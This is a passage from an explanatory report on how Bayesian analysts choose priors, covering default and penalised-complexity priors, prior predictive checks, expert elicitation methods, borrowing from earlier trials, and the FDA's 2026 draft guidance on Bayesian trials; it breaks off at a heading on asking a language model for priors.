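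For years, many analysts used an inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior on the variance τ², which the BUGS software manuals had made popular. It favours values near zero, as does the improper prior it approximates, which is proportional to 1/τ², although analysts meant it to be vague. The table shows the effect on the posterior.

| Prior on the spread between schools | Probability that τ is below 1 point | Estimate for the first school |
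|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on τ² | 60% | 8.5 |
| Uniform on τ | 10% | 11.4 |
| Exponential on τ, with a 1% chance of exceeding 30 | 20% | 9.4 |

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, used an example involving schools to show the problems with inverse-gamma priors. He recommended a uniform prior on τ, the standard deviation between groups, instead. With few groups, however, a uniform prior allows implausibly large values of τ. If the example had included only three schools, the posterior for τ would have had an infinite mean. For such cases Gelman suggested the half-t family, the positive halves of bell curves with heavier tails than the normal.

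Of the commonly used priors in this family, the half-Cauchy has the heaviest tail. Polson and Scott defend it as a default in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011), though they doubt that such a heavy tail suits models of yes-or-no outcomes. By 2018, Gelman's blog favoured the half-normal with a scale of 1, in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*. One reason to abandon the half-Cauchy is that, with a scale of 1, it gives a more than 1% chance of a spread above 50.

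Simpson and his co-authors proposed a more systematic method, penalised-complexity priors. It starts from a simple base model, here one in which all schools have the same effect, and makes larger departures from that model less probable. To measure a departure, the method takes the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a normal distribution with standard deviation τ and a base with a tiny standard deviation τ₀, the divergence is

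½ [τ²/τ₀² − 1 − log(τ²/τ₀²)]

As τ₀ shrinks, the first term dominates, and the distance approaches τ/τ₀, which is proportional to τ. The method then assumes that the prior density falls by the same proportion with every extra unit of distance. Only an exponential curve does this, so the prior is

p(τ) = λ exp(−λτ)

The analyst sets λ by naming a value U that τ probably won't exceed and a small probability α that it will. The chance of exceeding U is exp(−λU), so λ = −ln(α)/U. For the schools, an analyst who thinks τ has only a 1% chance of exceeding 30 points would set λ to 4.6/30, or about 0.15, which gives the exponential prior in the table. Because the method penalises a distance between models, it gives the same answer whether the analyst works with the standard deviation, the variance or the precision.

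In *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"* (2016), Robert and Rousseau object that ideas such as "base model" are conceptual rather than mathematical, and they doubt that the method extends beyond particular models. An example in the original paper supports them. When a quantity varies over time, the natural base model may treat successive values as unrelated or as all the same, depending on the application. Simpson and his co-authors claim only that their priors are useful, understandable and "better than doing nothing at all".

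Specialists haven't settled how heavy the prior's tail should be. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt suggest a half-normal prior for analysts who are confident of their scale, then an exponential, a half-t and finally a half-Cauchy as confidence falls. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, exponential and half-Cauchy tails performed about equally well, but normal tails did badly when the truth was moderately far from the base model.

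### Simulating data from the prior

Few people have intuitions about log-odds or the spread between groups, but surgeons know what the results of a trial could look like. A prior predictive check uses that knowledge by turning the prior into imaginary data. For a planned trial with 100 surgical patients, the check could go as follows:

1. Draw a value for the log-odds of death from the prior, say normal(0, 10).
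2. Convert it to a death rate. A draw of 7, for example, means that 99.9% of patients die.
3. Simulate 100 patients with that death rate and count the deaths.
4. Repeat these steps several thousand times.
5. Compare the imaginary trials with what surgeons consider possible.

With this prior, all 100 patients die in about 30% of the imaginary trials. No surgeon would find that plausible, so the analyst tries normal(0, 1.5), which lowers the figure to 0.2%. But most of the patients still die in about half of the trials, because the prior is symmetric around a death rate of 50%. Changing it to normal(−3, 1) puts 95% of the probability on death rates between 0.7% and 26%, and most patients die in fewer than 1 trial in 500. After ten real operations with no deaths, this prior gives an estimated death rate of 4.3%.

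The check is especially useful in models with many inputs, where each prior may look reasonable by itself. Suppose a model predicts death from 20 unrelated patient characteristics, each with rstanarm's default prior. The 20 effects add up to give a typical patient's log-odds of death a prior standard deviation of about 11. Before any data are used, the priors would then put the risk of death below 1% or above 99% for about two-thirds of patients. The normal(0, 10) prior has the same fault. The package can draw these imaginary data if the user changes one setting.

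In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn that many common plots used for these checks mislead when their built-in assumptions don't match the data. The comparison must rely on outside knowledge, because an analyst who adjusts the prior until it reproduces the trial's actual results is using the same data twice.

### Judging a prior together with the likelihood

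All these methods refer to the data the model could produce, even though a prior should logically come before the data. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) address this apparent contradiction by arguing that every prior is an approximation, and that how much its faults matter depends on the likelihood. An analyst therefore can't judge a default prior without knowing what kind of data it will be used with.

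Their main example is a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior gives a 99.2% probability that such parents are more likely to have girls. But the proportion of girls at birth is stable at about 48.5%, and known differences between groups are around half a point or less.

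A normal prior with a standard deviation of half a point lowers the estimated difference from 8 points to 0.2, and lowers the probability that the difference is positive to 64%. A prior with a standard deviation of a tenth of a point, which Gelman and his co-authors consider fully informative, lowers them to 0.007 points and 53%. The survey contains almost no information about differences of a realistic size, so the prior determines the answer. The same flat prior would have worked well for a quantity that could plausibly differ by 5 points or more.

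Whether a prior is good enough can also depend on the data. The common default priors give almost the same answer if a test succeeds in 40 of 75 trials, but different answers if it succeeds in all 75, as they did after ten operations without a death. After 75 successes in 75 trials, an engineer who needs to distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9% would have to choose the prior much more carefully.

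The authors accept that changing the prior after seeing the data is incoherent under Bayesian theory, but they regard some incoherence as unavoidable in practice. When it is clear from a study's design that the study will be uninformative, they advise collecting outside knowledge in advance. For priors in general, they suggest asking, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?"

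### Objections to default priors

One objection is that default priors encourage analysts to stop thinking. In a case like the 1964 survey, a flat prior fails visibly, but a weakly informative prior always returns an answer, so the analyst may not notice the problem. The 2008 paper responds that users can still run the analysis without a prior, and that the usual remedy, dropping the input that causes the failure, often discards the strongest predictor.

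Analysts can also measure how much a default prior influences the posterior. The blog post *Here's an idea for not getting tripped up with default priors* (2019) suggests dividing each parameter's posterior standard deviation by its prior standard deviation. If both distributions are normal, a ratio of 0.1 means the prior supplies only 1% of the posterior precision, while a ratio of 0.5 means it supplies 25%. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) found that the Cauchy(0, 2.5) prior carried about as much information as two to six observations in a lupus study with 55. Such measurements are better evidence that a prior is weak than the name "weakly informative" is.

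Critics also call the scales arbitrary, and the proponents largely agree. In the Stan forum thread *Reference for exponential prior for non-hierarchical models*, a user asked for a reference to support one recommended exponential prior and was told that "Andrew just made that up". The 2008 paper does offer some evidence for its choice. It compared priors on 45 datasets by fitting each model to four-fifths of the data and predicting the rest. A Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.75 predicted best, and both flat and Jeffreys priors did poorly. The paper still recommended a scale of 2.5, on the grounds that using less information than was available is more conservative. That reasoning is questionable, since in the 84% example the wider prior leads to the bolder conclusion.

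Flat priors also involve arbitrary choices. The forum user worked in a regulated field whose official guidelines include code with nearly flat priors. Analysts who copied the code had no trouble, while those who departed from it risked having to defend themselves. Regulators accepted the nearly flat priors because they were customary, which is no better a justification than the one the user was looking for.

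The most serious objection is that weakly informative priors do little to correct exaggerated estimates when real effects are small. In the study of attractive parents, a normal(0, 1) prior on the difference in log-odds lowers the estimate only from 8 points to 7.9, and the probability of a positive difference stays at 99%. The prior rules out effects that are absurd in general, but recognizing that 8 points is absurd requires knowledge of human births. Proponents accept this limit. Stan's guide says that no default suits every model and encourages careful use of more informative priors. The 2008 paper describes its own prior as a placeholder to which users can add what they know.

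## How is an expert's knowledge turned into a distribution?

For many quantities, only specialists know enough to supply an informative prior, and few of them think in probability distributions. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning a person's knowledge into a distribution. A facilitator who understands the procedure questions one or more experts on the subject.

The procedure needs structure because the wording and order of questions change people's answers. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes how the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) deals with this. SHELF is a package of templates and software that O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley.

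### Questioning one expert

Suppose a hospital wants a prior for the death rate after a new operation, and a facilitator questions a surgeon. They first agree on exactly what the rate measures, such as deaths within 30 days among adults. The facilitator collects the relevant studies and records in a dossier, which the surgeon reads before the questioning and can consult during it. The dossier counters the availability bias, the tendency to think an event more probable when examples come easily to mind. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an expert who has just seen a patient on a new drug develop a blood clot and therefore overrates the risk.

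After some training and a practice question, the facilitator asks for a plausible range. The surgeon says 5 to 150 deaths per 1,000 operations. The facilitator tests this range by asking the surgeon to imagine a report that the true figure is 160. If the surgeon would believe the report, the range is too narrow. Starting with the extremes counters overconfidence. In some studies that asked people for 95% intervals, as few as 65% contained the true value. O'Hagan adds that researchers may tend to pick questions with surprising answers, which could explain part of the shortfall.

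The facilitator avoids suggesting any numbers, because people tend to start from a number they have heard and adjust it too little. To demonstrate this bias, called anchoring, O'Hagan asked people on his courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. The two ends of the surgeon's own range also act as anchors, but they pull in opposite directions.

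The surgeon next gives a median of 37 per 1,000, the value that the death rate is equally likely to be above or below. The quartiles split each half into two equally likely parts, and the surgeon puts them at 22 and 60. O'Hagan prefers quartiles to a 95% interval because people can't judge small probabilities well. He asked one class how long to allow for a drive to Heathrow airport. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whether he first asked for a time they were 95% confident of beating or one they were "almost sure" of beating.

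The surgeon could instead place chips in about ten bins that cover the plausible range. Three chips in one bin and one in the next would mean the first is three times as probable. Experts find this easy, but they are tempted to arrange the chips in a pleasing shape and tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see. SHELF's guidance therefore recommends quartiles or tertiles, which divide the range into four or three equally likely parts.

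### Fitting a curve

Many distributions can fit an expert's three answers, so the facilitator picks a family of curves and uses software to find the one in that family that fits best. In the surgeon's case, Beta(2, 43) and a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed) both match all three answers to within a tenth of a percentage point.

| | Beta(2, 43) | Lognormal |
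|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, median, upper quartile | 2.2%, 3.8%, 6.0% | 2.2%, 3.6%, 6.0% |
| Probability that the death rate is below 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Probability that it is above 20% | 0.07% | 1.1% |
| Estimate after 0 deaths in 10 operations | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Estimate after 4 deaths in 10 operations | 11% | 18% |

The two curves match in the middle, but the lognormal makes a death rate above 20% about 17 times as probable. The difference hardly matters if the first ten patients all survive, but if four of them die, the estimates differ by seven percentage points. Nothing the surgeon has said so far favours either curve.

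The facilitator therefore tells the surgeon what each curve implies and asks whether the chance that more than a fifth of patients will die is closer to 1 in 1,500 or 1 in 90. The facilitator can also point out that Beta(2, 43) carries as much information as 45 operations. A surgeon who finds that too confident can revise the answers, and the facilitator then refits the curve.

### Asking about outcomes

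The surgeon could answer because deaths per 1,000 operations are easy to picture. Many models need priors on quantities that are harder to picture, such as the effect of age on the log-odds of death. Falconer and colleagues distinguish structural elicitation, in which the expert is asked about the parameter itself, from predictive elicitation, in which the expert is asked about observable results. To elicit the effect of age predictively, the facilitator might ask how many of 1,000 patients aged 50 would die, and how many of 1,000 aged 80. If the surgeon says 20 and 60, the log-odds rise by 1.14 over 30 years, or 0.38 per decade. The surgeon's uncertainty about the two counts determines the spread of the prior. A prior predictive check uses the same knowledge to test a prior that the analyst has already written down.

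Predictive questions take more time, and the analyst has to design them for each model and work backwards from the answers to a prior. But sometimes they are the only option. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that a neural network can have thousands of parameters with no meaning outside the model, so no expert could have an opinion about them.

### Bringing several experts to one distribution

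One surgeon may be unusually optimistic, so facilitators usually consult several experts. SHELF works best with about four to eight experts. They first write down their judgements privately, then discuss why they differ. In 2014 O'Hagan ran such a workshop for a UK Department of Health project. Five experts considered how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035, and their initial distributions varied widely.

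Discussion rarely makes experts agree completely. Under SHELF, they therefore judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. The five experts settled on a 20% probability that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of them had privately put it below 25%. O'Hagan questioned the figure, and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but he admits that the written record left out the exchange. The experts then rejected a first curve because it was symmetrical and chose a lognormal that started at −2%. They accepted that this simplification ruled out a fall of more than 2%.

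O'Hagan reports that experts have always managed to agree when he asked them to imagine this observer, but what they agreed on may not be accurate. Junior experts may defer to senior ones, and the effort to reach consensus can make a group overconfident. The facilitator should be suspicious if the group's distribution is narrower than the spread of private opinions and nothing in the discussion explains why.

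Delphi methods avoid these pressures by keeping the experts anonymous. The experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. After two or more rounds, the analyst averages the results. But the experts learn less from each other this way and are harder to train. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a version that asked for probabilities, the answers showed that experts had not read or not understood the emailed instructions. A variant called IDEA has two rounds with a facilitated discussion in between.

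### Averaging distributions

Analysts who average experts' distributions, or pool them, have to choose a formula. If expert i has the distribution fᵢ(θ) and the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the two usual choices are

linear pool: f(θ) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(θ)

logarithmic pool: f(θ) = k ∏ fᵢ(θ)^wᵢ

where k makes the total probability 1. The linear pool is an ordinary average of the curves, and the logarithmic pool is a geometric average.

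Suppose one surgeon's distribution for the death rate is normal with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and another's has a mean of 10% and the same standard deviation. With equal weights, the linear pool has two humps, one around each surgeon's estimate. The logarithmic pool is a single normal curve with a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. It gives a 68% probability that the death rate is between 6% and 8%. Each surgeon's own distribution gives that range a probability of only 2.3%, and therefore so does the linear pool.

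Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) use linear pooling partly for this reason in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. They also note that in a logarithmic pool, one expert who gives a value zero probability rules it out for the whole group. An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that updating each expert's distribution on new data and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. With fixed weights, the linear pool generally lacks this property.

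A common shortcut is to average the experts' medians and interval limits instead of pooling their distributions. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) call this a severe mistake. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged interval is 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to the true number, 200.

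### Weighting experts by their scores

Roger Cooke's classical method uses a linear pool that gives more weight to experts who score better. Besides estimating the quantities of interest, the experts answer seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median and the limits of a 90% interval. If their probabilities are right, then over many seed questions about 5% of the true answers should fall below the interval, 45% between its lower limit and the median, 45% between the median and its upper limit, and 5% above it.

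The accuracy score measures how far an expert's results depart from these proportions. If pᵢ are the four expected proportions and sᵢ are the observed ones over q questions, the analyst calculates

2q Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The score is the approximate probability that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would get a value at least this large by chance. For example, an expert who answers ten seed questions gets an accuracy score of 0.83 if two true answers fall outside the intervals, 0.10 if four do, and 0.002 if six do. These scores assume that the true answers outside the intervals are split evenly between the two sides, and that the rest are split evenly around the medians.

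A second score, for information, is higher for narrower intervals. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the accuracy and information scores, but is zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. Halving the width of the intervals only about doubles the information score, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow intervals. The weights can be very unequal. In 12 of the 33 studies analysed in Colson and Cooke's (2017) *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the weighted combination scored exactly the same as the best single expert.

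### Does weighting improve accuracy?

Analysts rarely learn the true values of the quantities of interest, so Colson and Cooke tested the method on the seed questions. They used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to compare the weighted pool with an equally weighted one, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted pool had the better combined score (accuracy times information) in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions, and the weighted pool scored higher in 42 of the studies.

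The weighted pools did better overall because they were narrower. Their average accuracy score on the questions kept for testing was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. An analyst who worries more about overconfidence than vagueness could prefer equal weights from the same results.

For single-number predictions, most of the gain came from pooling the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians. A plain average of the medians had typical errors 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted pool's median and 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted pool's median, so the equally weighted pool's errors were only about 13% larger than the weighted pool's.

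Earlier tests had been less favourable. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) questioned whether the scoring encourages honest answers and whether the advantage lasts beyond the questions used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. Weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two larger analyses by other researchers used the same approach, and only one found a significant advantage.

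Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time biases the test against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both forecasts fit the data equally well, and the pool correctly gives 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's forecast fits four times as well as the second's, so the pool gives tails only a 32% chance. The analyst then tests the pool on the removed tail. The example shows that the bias is real, but it doesn't show how much of Clemen's result the bias explains.

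Critics also doubt that a few seed questions can identify the better experts. Williams and colleagues report that Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, while many studies use about ten questions. Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts were noise by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the scrambled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

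This is good evidence that some experts judge uncertainty better than others, at least on seed questions. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the accuracy test at the conventional 5% level, so an analyst has reason to check any expert's probabilities. But O'Hagan points out that none of these tests used the quantities the experts were there to assess. He says we can't yet tell which of the main procedures is most accurate, because nobody has randomly assigned enough real experts to each.

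Williams and colleagues compared SHELF directly with Cooke's method in an elicitation for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Equal weights, Cooke's weights and SHELF all did better than the individual experts on questions with known answers, and SHELF did best. The study used only one group of experts, so it is weak evidence about other groups. Those experts had also answered the questions individually before discussing them.

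### A trial with an elicited prior

Polyarteritis nodosa, a severe inflammation of the blood vessels, affects about one child in a million. The standard treatment, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer, so doctors wanted to know whether a safer drug, mycophenolate, works nearly as well. A conventional trial would have needed 513 patients per drug and taken well over 30 years. The planners of the MYPAN trial expected to recruit 40 patients in total and decided to combine the trial's results with a prior elicited from experts.

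*Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-day meeting at which 15 specialists produced a prior distribution. They practised by guessing the proportion of pink blocks in a jar and watching their distributions change as volunteers drew samples. Each specialist then worked alone to answer questions about two drugs, including the most likely rate of remission within six months on cyclophosphamide and the chance that mycophenolate was better. One expert put that chance at 63% and another at 10%.

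The group discussed these differences and reached a consensus by majority. Its prior for the remission rate on cyclophosphamide carried only as much information as data from 5 patients, but its prior for the difference between the drugs carried as much as data from 39 patients on each drug, almost twice the size of the planned trial. The prior for the difference was even stronger before the facilitators showed the experts its effective sample size.

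The organisers also had unpublished results from a trial of the same drugs in a related disease, mostly in adults. They asked the experts how relevant that trial was, then revealed its results and invited them to revise their answers. Remission rates had been 74% on cyclophosphamide and 73% on mycophenolate, with 70 patients on each. Because the experts discounted the trial for relevance, it added the equivalent of only 9 patients per drug to the prior for the difference between the drugs.

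*Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa* reports that MYPAN eventually recruited 11 children. The table gives 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| | Prior estimate of remission | Children in remission | Posterior estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclophosphamide | 74% (51% to 86%) | 4 of 5 | 75% (57% to 86%) |
| Mycophenolate | 71% (45% to 85%) | 4 of 6 | 71% (51% to 83%) |

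The conclusion that the drugs have similar remission rates therefore rests mainly on the specialists' opinions and the earlier trial. Those specialists had volunteered, and Hampson and colleagues acknowledge that others might have held different views. The elicitation added a record, made before the trial, of what the specialists believed and how strongly, which researchers can check against later data.

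### Why elicitation is rare

Few analysts who use Bayesian models follow a process like this. Mikkola and colleagues give technical, practical and social reasons, which they say are based partly on their own experience with users of modelling software.

The main technical problem is that most models have many parameters, and separate priors for each don't show how an expert's beliefs about them are connected. In the hospital example, a surgeon who learned that the death rate was higher than expected at age 50 would probably also expect a higher rate at age 80. In one method, the analyst asks the expert, for every pair of quantities, how probable it is that both are above their medians or both are below. With 20 quantities, that means 190 extra questions. Methods that need fewer questions usually work only for particular kinds of model.

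Elicitation tools don't connect to the software analysts use to build their models, so changing the model can mean starting again. Testing whether the tools help is also slow, because skilled people need weeks or months to build a realistic model. The social reason is partly circular, since few organisations will pay for better tools until there is a well-known success, which is less likely without those tools. Mikkola and colleagues also mention the long-standing reluctance to let subjective opinion into science.

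Elicitation also takes a lot of experts' time. O'Hagan's one-day workshop produced three distributions after a morning of training and preparation. He considers this a small effort compared with collecting equally informative data, but accepts that it may be unnecessary when the data will be strong or the decision doesn't depend on the quantity being estimated. Analysts who need an informative prior but can't assemble a panel can use published studies, and some have tried asking a language model the elicitation questions.

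## Can earlier studies or a language model supply the prior?

The experts in the MYPAN trial heavily discounted results from a related disease. Analysts who have earlier studies but no expert panel need another way to decide how much to discount them. Counting an earlier study in full assumes that its patients, treatments and measurements match those in the new study, but ignoring it discards information. The same problem arises when a language model suggests the prior, except that the analyst doesn't know which studies, if any, the suggestion is based on.

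### Discounting an earlier study

Suppose a hospital is about to perform 40 operations of a kind it has never done before, and a study elsewhere recorded 20 deaths in 200 such operations. An analyst who starts from the uniform prior and counts the earlier study in full gets a Beta(21, 181) prior for the death rate. That prior carries as much weight as data from 202 operations, about five times as many as the hospital will perform.

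A power prior reduces this weight by raising the earlier study's likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

p(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) × p(D₀ | θ)^a

Here D₀ is the earlier data and p₀(θ) is the prior the analyst would have used without them. For a proportion, the power a multiplies the earlier counts. With a = 0.2, the 20 deaths and 180 survivals count as 4 and 36, the prior becomes Beta(5, 37), and each earlier patient counts a fifth as much as a new one. The analyst can't learn the right value of a from the earlier study and has to choose it from knowledge of how the two hospitals differ.

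When there are several earlier studies, the differences between them suggest how much a new hospital might differ too. A meta-analytic prior assumes that the true death rates in all the hospitals, including the new one, vary around a common mean with standard deviation τ, usually on the log-odds scale. If there are k earlier studies of equal size, each with sampling variance s², the prior for the new hospital has the variance

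τ² + (τ² + s²)/k

The first term allows for the new hospital's distance from the mean, and the second for uncertainty about the mean. Adding studies shrinks only the second. Suppose five earlier studies each followed 200 operations, the typical death rate is 10%, and τ is 0.3, so that most hospitals' true rates lie between about 6% and 17%. The 1,000 earlier operations then provide as much information about the new hospital's death rate as about 93 operations there, and an unlimited number of earlier studies would provide only as much as about 123. If τ were zero, all 1,000 would count in full. Analysts usually have to estimate τ from the same few studies, so how much the earlier data count can depend heavily on the prior for τ, as it did for the eight schools.

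An analyst with only one earlier source can instead state how biased it might be. *B-CALM* (2026), which describes a method for adding observational data to small randomised trials, puts a normal prior on the bias. An analyst who is 95% sure that the observational estimate of a treatment's effect is wrong by less than 0.4 units gives the bias a standard deviation of 0.4/1.96, or about 0.20. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the observational data can never count for more than about 50 trial patients per group, even with a million records. The paper recommends repeating the analysis with several limits on the bias, from zero to infinity.

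### When the new data contradict the old

Suppose 12 of the hospital's 40 patients die, three times the earlier rate. Under the Beta(21, 181) prior, the chance of 12 or more deaths was about 0.2%. This is a prior–data conflict, meaning that the observed data were very unlikely under the prior.

A power prior with a fixed a borrows the same amount whether or not there is a conflict. Other methods borrow less as the conflict grows. One of the simplest is a robust mixture, which combines an informative prior with a vague one:

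p(θ) = w × p_informative(θ) + (1 − w) × p_vague(θ)

The weight w is the probability, judged in advance, that the earlier study applies to the new patients. Suppose the analyst sets it to 0.8 and uses the uniform prior as the vague component. The update after 12 deaths goes as follows:

1. The informative component gave exactly 12 deaths a probability of 0.12%. The uniform component gave them 2.4%, because it makes every number of deaths from 0 to 40 equally likely.
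2. Multiplying each probability by its component's weight gives 0.094% and 0.49%.
3. Dividing by the total lowers the weight on the earlier study from 80% to 16%.
4. The two components, each updated in the usual way, now have means of 13.6% and 31.0%. Averaging them with the new weights gives an estimated death rate of 28.2%.

The table compares the methods for three possible outcomes.

| Treatment of the earlier study | Estimate after 4 deaths in 40 | After 8 deaths | After 12 deaths |
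|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 11.9% | 21.4% | 31.0% |
| Counted in full | 10.3% | 12.0% | 13.6% |
| Power prior, a = 0.2 | 11.0% | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Robust mixture, w = 0.8 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 28.2% |

With 12 deaths, the power prior gives an estimate about halfway between the two studies, while under the mixture the earlier study has little influence. With 8 deaths, the mixture's estimate is closer to the earlier study than the power prior's is. Eight deaths is twice the earlier rate, but that difference is too small to shift much weight away from the informative component, which keeps 86%. The mixture therefore protects the analyst better against a large conflict between the studies than against a moderate one.

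The vague component also needs a sensible width. Suppose an earlier trial estimated a treatment's effect as 0 with a standard error of 1, and a new trial of the same size finds an effect of 4. If the analyst starts with equal weights on the earlier result and a normal(0, 10) component, the new data reduce the weight on the earlier result from 50% to 12%. With a normal(0, 1,000) component, they raise it to 93%, because such a wide distribution makes any particular result very improbable. An analyst who widened the vague component to be cautious would therefore rely more on the earlier trial, even though the new result contradicts it.

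### What the FDA asks for

Drug companies have already used borrowing to win approval. The main analysis of a phase 3 trial of Rebyota, a transplant of bacteria that prevents a recurrent gut infection, formally included data from an earlier phase 2 trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. In draft guidance of January 2026, the agency says a company should specify and justify the full prior in the trial's protocol. The justification required depends on the kind of prior.

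The FDA expects the least justification for noninformative priors, though it wants companies to check what these imply on other scales. It says sceptical priors have not been standard practice but could be reasonable, for example to keep a trial from ending early on results that are favourable by chance. It expects the most justification for informative priors. The company should explain why a trial without borrowing isn't feasible, search for all the relevant evidence under criteria fixed in advance, and show that it didn't select favourable studies. It should also report the prior's effective sample size and simulate what happens if the new data contradict the prior.

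In most Bayesian trials, the criterion for success takes the form

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit (not the power in a power prior), and c is the posterior probability required. In the Pfizer trial, a was an efficacy of 30% and c was 98.6%. When the prior is noninformative, a company can choose c so that a useless drug would succeed in at most 2.5% of trials, the usual limit on this error, which statisticians call the type I error rate. When the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, the FDA allows a direct reading. A 98% probability that the drug works leaves a 2% probability that it doesn't, and the company and the agency can discuss whether 2% is small enough. A third approach weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

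A made-up example shows why the discount matters. An adult trial estimates a drug's effect as 2, with a standard error of 1. The company plans a children's trial of the same size, which succeeds if Pr(d > 0) > 0.975, where d is the effect in children. If the adult result is the prior without a discount, the probability of benefit is 97.7% before any child has taken the drug, and a drug that did nothing in children would succeed in 22% of trials. With a power prior with a = 0.25, the prior probability of benefit is 84%, and a useless drug would succeed in 4.5% of trials. The FDA warns about undiscounted adult evidence for this reason and suggests a prior centred on a similar benefit but with a wider spread.

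Yet the FDA advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much an analysis borrows. The calculation assumes that the drug has no effect, which contradicts a prior under which it probably has one. *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"* (2026) agrees that such calculations often seem a distraction when priors are informative, and recommends building possible conflict into the model through a variance between studies, a mixture or heavy tails. But the adult evidence may mislead, and readers can see from the 22% what would happen if it did. Reviewers would still get this information, because the simulations the FDA requests must include the case of no effect.

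The guidance also separates the analysis prior, which produces the final result, from design priors, which describe the effects a company might expect when planning the trial. If the children's trial uses the discounted prior for its analysis, its chance of success is 59% when the design prior is the adult result, and 31% when the design prior has the same spread but is centred on half the adult effect. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) objects that an investigator who plans with an informative prior and analyses with a noninformative one must hold two different beliefs at once. The objection is weaker if design priors are scenarios rather than beliefs, and the FDA treats them as scenarios by asking for several, including pessimistic ones. The same paper finds that an investigator's calculations understate the risk of a wrong conclusion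 when the reviewer holds a different prior, and that the gap grows with the number of early looks at the data.

Public comments on the draft closed on 13 March 2026, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026), a note from the law firm Goodwin. No final version appears to have been published. The October discussion paper on type I errors still calls the guidance a draft, as does *All About That Bayes* (2026), a focus group study of software engineering researchers published in November. Europe's medicines regulator expects to publish its own paper on Bayesian methods in 2028, according to Nafie's *RWE Collaborative Comment Letter on Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials*.

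### Too many demands or too few?

Industry's main complaint is the paperwork. RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance* reports that PhRMA, the American drug companies' trade group, thinks some of the evaluation and documentation requirements could discourage companies from using certain Bayesian methods. PhRMA also wants regulators in different countries to agree on guidelines. Meeting the requirements takes considerable work. *bayprior* (2026), which presents software for documenting priors, notes that the FDA calls for sensitivity analyses without prescribing tools for them, and that existing packages each handle only one stage of the process. But without the documentation, a reviewer couldn't tell a fair summary of earlier trials from a selection of the most favourable ones.

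*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* (2026), a September paper written in response to the FDA's announcement, argues for more caution. Its central warning is that a biased prior biases the result, so Bayesian analyses need special safety features. The paper recommends basing an informative prior on published empirical research instead of one expert's opinion, and keeping the amount of information in it realistic given the data that exist. It also recommends that each report include a reference analysis without the informative prior, and that Bayesian analyses supplement conventional ones rather than replace them.

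The paper also suggests translating a prior into data and asking where those data came from. In the children's example, the undiscounted prior has the same influence as a second children's trial of equal size that found an effect of 2. A reviewer would ask how the investigators in a real trial assigned treatments and measured outcomes, and should ask the same about the evidence behind the prior. Elicited priors like MYPAN's, which rested mostly on opinion, do poorly by this standard. But the disease is so rare that an analyst who insisted on published data might have almost nothing to use.

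### Asking a language model

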